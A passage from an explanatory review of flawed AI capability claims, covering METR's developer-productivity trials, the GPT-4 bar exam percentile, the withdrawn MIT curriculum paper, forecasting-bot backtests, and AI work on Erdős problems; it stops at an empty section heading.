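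The developers had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. But they overestimated how much time AI would save overall. They may have confused ease with speed, since some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial. Others noticed no difference in effort.

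People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, another AI coding assistant. Programmers in that trial completed a short, standardized task 56 percent faster with the assistant, but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. So no single correction would turn people's estimates of their speedup into the actual figure.

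### The follow-up and its minus signs

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reported the results in February. The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

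| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that AI saved time, so work that took the returning developers 100 minutes without AI took about 82 with it. METR's phrase for this, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, even reported that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", although it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

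Other readers overstated the new figure in posts that presented it as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to these posts because METR itself considered the data too compromised to be reliable. Both intervals in the follow-up also include zero.

The change between the trials is harder to attribute to chance. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the +19 and −18 percent estimates are about 2.2 standard errors apart, which would be unusual if nothing had changed. Better tools could explain the change, but only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and their pay and choice of tasks had also changed.

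### Why METR distrusted its own data

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those METR surveyed said they were withholding tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer quoted by METR (2026) avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay probably added to this reluctance, so the refusals do not reflect only how useful people found AI.

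The developers withheld these tasks before the coin flip, so the comparison was still fair for the tasks they did submit, but those tasks no longer represented their typical work. A more basic problem was that developers left some tasks unfinished because the coin flip had ruled out AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people mainly abandon long tasks, the average time without AI is too short, and AI appears to save less time than it does. In the first trial, developers failed to finish only 13 of the tasks they had committed to, split almost evenly between those with and without AI.

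Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Counting all the waiting time would make work with AI look slower than it was, and counting too little would make it look faster. METR considered this less serious than the people and tasks missing from the study.

Withholding the tasks that AI speeds up most lowers the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes each and two take 20. Doing all ten with AI takes 8 × 95 + 2 × 20 = 800 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 20 percent. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial includes only the other eight, which take 760 minutes instead of 800, a saving of 5 percent.

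The error can even make a speedup look like a slowdown. If the eight ordinary tasks took 105 minutes with AI, the trial would show a 5 percent slowdown, although AI would have cut the total time by 12 percent. A larger trial would not help, because it would only estimate the wrong number more precisely.

More generally, let *w* be the withheld tasks' share of total working time without AI. If *S* is the percentage change in time on the submitted tasks and *H* the change on the withheld ones, the effect on all the work is

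*E* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wH*

For the new developers, *S* was −4 percent. If they withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time it took, the overall effect would be 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−50), or about −13 percent. Both of those inputs are made up, and the real ones can't be calculated from the trial because it has no times for tasks that nobody submitted. METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias, but the missing developers were probably the most enthusiastic users of AI.

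### Surveys and later measurements

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The two measures differ because people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have bothered with. Building a chart in ten minutes instead of three hours adds little value if the chart hardly matters.

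METR warned readers against taking these survey answers at face value and cited the overestimates from its own trial. Similarly, respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown, though in a different group of people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though their work may also differ from that of other respondents. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

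Evidence from actual work also points to gains, but it measures different things. METR (2026) studied records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treated these figures as a soft upper bound because people choose to use an agent where it helps most. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies as they adopted AI tools. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was review, which took longer and more often led to revisions.

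METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also doesn't measure how long programmers take to complete their tasks.

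METR returned to random assignment at the end of November 2026. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on the same problem, making a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The fixed task prevented participants from withholding tasks they would hate to do by hand, and nobody had to work without AI. However, the pilot compares two generations of AI, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves compared with no AI.

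None of this refutes the first trial. Neither its critics nor METR found a flaw that would account for the slowdown, although the small sample leaves some doubt that the slowdown was real. The claim that AI slows programmers down now covers only experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. Newer tools probably don't slow down even these developers. The estimate for returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, and the missing tasks probably hid part of the gain. The evidence for this change comes from that flawed follow-up and from indirect sources, because METR has not yet managed a clean repeat of the original comparison.

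## Three claims of human-level performance: the bar exam, the MIT curriculum and a forecasting bot

The Apple and METR studies found less capability than most people expected. Other findings erred in the opposite direction. Three of the best known compared a version of GPT-4 with a human standard: the American bar exam, the coursework for a degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a crowd of forecasters. They date from March 2023 to September 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved, so even the corrected figures don't describe current AI. The flaws are still worth knowing because they couldn't be seen from the headline numbers.

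### The bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam require 270. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297 and noted that it was above even Arizona's threshold of 273.

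The score was well documented, but the percentile was not. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had explained how it calculated percentiles for other exams but not for this one. The organization that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles. Law professors Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, whose team tested GPT-4, mentioned in a footnote that a chart from a recent sitting put the model near the 90th percentile. Martínez found a matching chart from Illinois for February 2019, on which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

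Illinois holds the exam in July and February, and most people who take it in February have already failed in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. In February 2023, 35 percent of them passed, compared with 62 percent of first-time takers. The same 298 points therefore beat a larger share of the candidates in February than in July. Martínez worked out GPT-4's percentile for four groups:

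| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The Illinois rows come from published charts for an exam similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam. For the other two rows, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). First-time takers average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice half, and the scoring system gives the written half about the same average, so their mean total is 287.6. Martínez derived the spread from New York's pass rate, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which under this assumption is higher than about 62 percent of first-time takers' scores.

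To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, we have to remove everyone below 270. If *F*(*s*) is the share of first-time takers who score below *s*, the new percentile is

(*F*(298) − *F*(270)) / (1 − *F*(270))

About 31 percent of first-time takers score below 270, which gives (0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69, or about 45 percent. The paper's abstract says 48 percent, which is the figure for a score of 300. The estimates for each half of the exam are rougher for this group because Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that half. This assumes that anyone who scores below 135 on one half fails the whole exam, which he acknowledges is implausible.

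The best comparison group depends on what the percentile is for. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez considers first-time takers the most accurate group, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. A reader might reasonably prefer all July takers, but GPT-4 falls well below the top tenth in all three groups.

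Martínez also checked the score by running the multiple-choice half 50 times. GPT-4 answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7 percent. Changing the prompt affected accuracy more than chance did. A bare request to answer the question lowered it to 70.9 percent, while a prompt with sample questions and explanations raised it to 79.5 percent. If the written score stayed the same, that higher accuracy would bring the total to 304, about six points more than OpenAI reported and about the 68th percentile of first-time takers. A better prompt would therefore have helped GPT-4, but not enough to make the original claim true.

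The written half is harder to check. Official graders follow a detailed rubric, train for the task and practice on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and Bommarito's team had legal training but reported no training in grading bar exams. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, but the scores of those answers aren't public. At first, the team also knew which answers were GPT-4's. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks were as high or higher. That reduces the concern about bias, but apparently these lawyers had no rubric either. Small grading errors would matter for the percentile. If the true written score was nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

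Katz and Bommarito accepted that essay marking varies somewhat, but thought it unlikely to turn a pass into a fail. They were probably right, because GPT-4 passed by 28 points. Martínez's paper includes no reply from OpenAI, which had described its percentile estimates as conservative. GPT-4's pass therefore stands, but the claim that it scored in the top tenth is overturned. Martínez adds that essays resemble a lawyer's work more than multiple-choice questions do, which would make the 15th percentile the most relevant figure for anyone thinking of replacing lawyers. That figure is also the least certain, because it depends on both the disputed marking and the rough method of removing people who failed.

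### The MIT curriculum

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) presented 4,550 questions with solutions, taken from problem sets and exams in the courses that MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The paper reported that GPT-3.5 could solve a third of the curriculum, and that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, solved every question in a test set without images.

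The paper appeared as a preprint, before peer review, on 15 June and spread quickly on social media. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read it the next morning. They doubted its method within an hour and its data within two hours. They audited the questions, the prompts and the grading.

Some of the questions were incomplete, as Analytics India Magazine also reported, so nobody could have answered them from the text provided. This alone made the perfect score suspicious. By the scoring formula given earlier, a model can score 100 percent on a benchmark with broken tasks only if it passes those too, so GPT-4 had apparently given satisfactory answers to questions that lacked the necessary information.

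The prompts explained part of this. The researchers used few-shot prompting, which means showing a model a few worked examples before the question it has to answer. The students found that some of these examples were near-copies of the test questions, with solutions. Chowdhuri and colleagues compared GPT-4 to a student who is fed the answers just before a test. Few-shot prompting is a normal way to test what a model can do, and Martínez used it on the bar exam, but it becomes leakage when an example gives away the answer. Courses often reuse a problem with small changes, so anyone who draws the examples and the test from the same course material has to check for overlap.

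The grading also leaked information. GPT-4 graded the answers with access to the correct solution. If it rejected an answer, the software prompted the model again in a different way until an answer passed or the methods ran out. This helped even if the model never saw the solution, because each rejection showed that the last answer was wrong, which students don't find out during an exam.

Some arithmetic shows how much this can inflate a score. If a model has probability *p* of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it passes at least once in *n* attempts with probability

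1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five attempts at each question, a model that is right 58 percent of the time would pass almost 99 percent of questions, and one that guesses at random among four options would pass 76 percent. More attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty, about 23 percent of the questions the model can't answer will pass within five attempts. A real model tends to repeat its errors, so these effects would usually be smaller, but they would all raise the score.

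A test of hacking ability can fairly allow retries, because a hacker can try an attack many times and will notice when it works. A person taking an exam has no such signal, so the reported score showed how often an acceptable answer turned up somewhere in a series of attempts, with someone else picking it out.

The students began to repeat the test with a single attempt at each question and no worked examples. Of the first 96 answers they graded, about a third of the set, 58 percent were correct and 32 percent were wrong. Each of the rest was either mostly correct or a response to an invalid question. The margin of error for this sample is about 10 percentage points either way. The grading was provisional, since volunteers with expert knowledge had done some of it and the students had not yet double-checked the marks. The 58 percent score is far below 100 percent and is a reasonable estimate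 of GPT-4's unaided performance, but it probably understates what GPT-4 could have achieved with legitimate help, because the students used the simplest kind of prompt.

Iddo Drori, the last author listed, withdrew the preprint on 24 June, nine days after it was posted. The same day, three of his co-authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a public statement about it. The students who had criticized the paper asked readers not to blame the undergraduates on the team, because the researchers who supervised the work were responsible for checking it. According to iSchools' *News Feature*, the Chronicle of Higher Education covered the students' criticism in July.

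### The forecasting bot

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, released FiveThirtyNine, a bot that estimated the probability of future events. The bot was a set of instructions that had GPT-4o search for news, list reasons for and against an outcome, and then choose a probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The bot's accuracy was 87.7 percent, give or take 1.4, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0 percent. They reasoned that since crowds usually forecast better than individuals, a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman.

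A test like this is called a backtest. Researchers choose a past date, restrict the system to what people knew then, and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. This gives results immediately, whereas a test on future events can take months. It works only if no information from after the chosen date reaches the system. To ensure this, Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's training cutoff, which they took to be October 2023, and on the search engine's date filter, which they used to exclude later articles.

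The date filter was an obvious weakness. CAIS's example question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. One reader who commented on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a version of the announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong, searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and excluded everything after September 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The reader later found that CAIS's software did check the last-modified dates listed on pages, so this article may never have reached the bot. But many pages don't give that date accurately.

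The order of search results can also reveal what happened later, even if every article is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the Covid-19 pandemic. Today's search engine ranks old pages partly by what turned out to matter. An article that correctly predicted an event may therefore rank above one that got it wrong, and a bot that reads the top results will seem better at forecasting than it is. Filtering out articles that contain later information can't fix this, because these articles contain none. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simpler search method, or one built before the events in question, but either would probably find worse material.

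Training data leaks in a similar way. A company states a cutoff date to warn users that a model may lack information about later events, but the model may still have some. Danny Halawi, a researcher who had worked on an earlier forecasting system, pointed out that GPT-4o had learned that Mike Johnson became speaker of the US House of Representatives, an event from the end of October 2023 that was also the subject of a Metaculus question. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o to give the date of a US–China summit in mid-November 2023 by telling it that its cutoff was November. They add that this might have been a lucky guess, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit.

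Even a system with no outside information can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that someone is asking. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a bot on an old question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. If the answer were yes, nobody could know it in 2025, so a bot that knows the test date can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and found it in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one widely used set and at least 10 percent in another. Researchers can avoid it by keeping only questions whose answers would be known by the test date whatever the outcome, but this leaves fewer questions.

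Questions written from news reports after the event have a related problem. News covers what happened much more than what didn't, and a writer who knows the outcome tends to include odd details. One such set included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Simple classifiers could correctly answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in that set from such clues, without forecasting.

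Two other problems would remain even if no information from after the forecast date leaked into a backtest. If a model can find human forecasts in its training data or search results, it can match the crowd by copying it. And because many questions depend on the same few events, an overconfident guess can outscore a well-calibrated forecast. A system that puts all its probability on one candidate in a presidential election has an even chance of ranking first on all the political questions that depend on the result, while a well-calibrated system almost never ranks first.

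Halawi reran CAIS's software on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023 and compared Brier scores, a standard measure of forecasting error. For *N* yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

(1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The crowd scored 0.141 and the bot 0.195, about halfway between the crowd and knowing nothing. Both answered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the difference between them by themselves. But this was one critic's quick rerun, and some readers wanted someone else to repeat it before they trusted it.

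The bot also gave inconsistent forecasts, which is a weakness regardless of which questions are chosen to test it. A reader asked it whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it answered 35, 30 and 30 percent. The probability can't fall as the deadline moves later, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

CAIS had already addressed some of these concerns in a list of limitations. Phan and colleagues wrote that the bot did poorly on very recent events and gave inconsistent probabilities, and that by "superhuman" they meant about as accurate as a crowd, not better in every respect. The LessWrong version no longer called the bot superhuman, but the version on CAIS's own site still did. Metaculus offered to pay the bot's running costs if CAIS entered it in a live tournament.

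The claim was part of a trend. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (nikos, 2024) criticized four papers from that year. It was written on behalf of FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems and acknowledged that it would lose business if a simple bot could do the job. Most later claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters also relied on past questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review from May of that year.

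### AI forecasters on live questions

Nobody can leak the answer to a question about the future. Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments on such questions in which bots face ten professional forecasters, called Pros. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. To represent AI, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten leading bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, it chose those bots by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so that a bot couldn't be selected because of luck on the questions both sides answered. The latest figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A negative score means the Pros did better.

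| Tournament | Bot team's score against Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

CAIS announced its bot in the third quarter of 2024, when a team of the best bots was clearly losing to the Pros. The Pros are probably a tougher opponent than an ordinary Metaculus crowd, so that loss doesn't directly refute CAIS's claim, but it makes the claim much less plausible. The near-tie in 2026 doesn't vindicate the claim, because different, much stronger systems achieved it.

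The near-tie in the summer is also compatible with a modest advantage for the Pros. A rough calculation from Wilson's significance test suggests that either side could have a true lead of up to about six points, which rules out a gap like the one in 2025. People still top the individual rankings. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that also uses questions about the future, compares AI with superforecasters, people whose past predictions were exceptionally accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between several AI systems and superforecasters was no longer statistically significant. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet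 on outcomes. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute compares the two groups using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this old baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its criticism is sound, if limited. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although they usually do better in teams. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large lead at Metaculus, which used live human opponents, but that evidence is out of date because neither of the 2026 tournaments shows such a lead.

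Its other objection is that AI systems may be copying the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Copying a good price is an easy way to get a good score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results of 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none had beaten the market price after correcting for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Parity between AI and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as the market, and it is weak evidence that the AI could produce such forecasts without a market price. The Metaculus tournaments give better evidence of independent skill, at least to the extent that bots had no other human forecasts to consult.

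In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he concluded that they were now close. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. He compares such results to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

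Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, went further in November, writing that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. The live results support "equals" better than "beats". Most of these systems are specialized, with software for research and for combining several forecasts, and Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the economy. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier.

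Progress in AI has been especially hard to predict, for both people and AI systems. In November 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening by the end of the year at 5 percent.

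## The withdrawn claim about Erdős problems, and the solutions that followed

The bar exam and the MIT curriculum tested GPT-4 on questions that people had already answered. In October 2025, OpenAI staff appeared to claim that GPT-5 had solved mathematical problems nobody had solved before. The problems were among the thousands posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Some of them are deep, and some are problems that hardly anyone had looked at. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on a website that lists each one as open or solved.

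### Ten solutions that already existed

The episode began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the web page for Problem 339, and it found a paper with the solution on the first try. According to Scientific American, Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI, and together they looked for lost solutions to other problems.

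On 11 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked in a post that GPT-5 had solved a problem by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke later wrote that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, left out that the solutions already existed. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes his post as saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

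Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post then disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized. Bubeck, who had also used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions", later wrote that his excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own". Marcus added this statement to his essay *Erdosgate*.

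Sawhney and Sellke reported in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. This took more than an ordinary web search. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and is cited by roughly 700 later works. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general statement, so a search for the problem's wording could easily miss it. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overrated partial progress.

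They also reported one case in which GPT-5 contributed a new idea. They combined it with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site to settle Problem 848. So a month after the withdrawal, there was already some sound evidence that a model could contribute to new mathematics.

### Why a correct proof may not be new

A proof can be checked for correctness on its own, but whether it is new depends on what people have already written. If a solution already exists, a model may have looked it up, reproduced it from training data or worked it out again independently. The resulting proofs can look the same, so checking the logic won't show which of these happened.

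For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Mathematicians examined the answers that passed the agent's own check.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
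| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős apparently meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, some of them partial | 4 |

The last number was once nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, consulted outside experts and published its results. None of the reductions happened because someone found a mathematical mistake. The team spent more effort tracing earlier solutions and establishing what Erdős had meant than checking the proofs.

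Some of the earlier solutions were in unlikely places. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered Problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection contest for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team read the agent's reasoning logs and concluded that it had not copied such solutions directly, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

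Mathematicians can settle most doubts about correctness with a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. But the computer checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) emphasizes. In May 2026, a DeepMind team announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine formal statements came from only seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. For one of the others, the answer depended on which definition of "density" Erdős had in mind.

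Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Citing the wiki, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Someone may still find an earlier solution to any problem whose solution is classed as new, so Feng and colleagues call their own classification an upper bound on novelty.

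### The first new solutions

The next claim of a first also failed. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first time a model had resolved an Erdős problem fully autonomously and before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes Barreto's request that everyone on the site search the literature more carefully.

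By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. An AI tool called Aristotle produced a formal proof, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, but noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and solvable by known methods.

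How the model was prompted affected the results here too. When Barreto and Price told GPT-5.2 that a problem was unsolved, it made little progress, so they learned to word their prompts as if the problem were easier. A tester who told the model that each problem was open might have concluded that it couldn't solve any of them.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous 1946 conjecture by Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

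Erdős found a better way to use the grid. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a typical point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into units and gives about 6*n* pairs. Distances whose squares are sums of two squares in more ways give still more pairs, and Erdős showed that the number can reach

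*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, which means that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1 + δ) once *n* was large enough.

The OpenAI model proved that this is false. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

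The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems called number fields. An obvious way to generalize the grid is to choose one number field and use more and more prime numbers to create equal distances. Sawin explains that this only reproduces Erdős's result, whichever field one chooses, so mathematicians had little reason to try a sequence of fields. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved to ever more complex fields. Known theorems guarantee that suitable fields exist.

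Sellke and Sawhney, who had run the October literature search, verified the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, then checked it and published a simplified version with their comments. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the proof in almost 15,000 lines of Lean. It assumes two earlier theorems that the proof cites, and a second, independent formalization assumes the same two theorems.

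The disproof was new, but *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces its main ideas to earlier work in number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine coauthors, objected that the AI paper did not properly credit closely related ideas. She also believes that the same group of experts could have found the counterexample a month earlier if anyone had asked them to look for one. Another coauthor, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and failed. He had thought of increasing the fields' complexity but found the idea intimidating, and he warns against calling a completed proof obvious in hindsight.

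Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, suggests a way to make such judgments less subjective. Suppose an expert needs *k* bits of hints to reconstruct the proof in time *t*. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. Gowers guesses that this proof needs fairly short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample", and that a celebrated human proof about a related problem would need longer ones. He still would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

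A famous success doesn't show how often a model succeeds, and Wood pointed out that the announcement left out the failures. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom addressed this in September 2026 with a benchmark named after Epoch's older FrontierMath. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a $300 budget per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five in total, at a cost of over $220,000. The five include Problem 1, a 1931 question about how tightly one can pack whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The benchmark requires proofs in Lean, which may understate the models' ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalize it.

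### A refuted argument and a false conclusion

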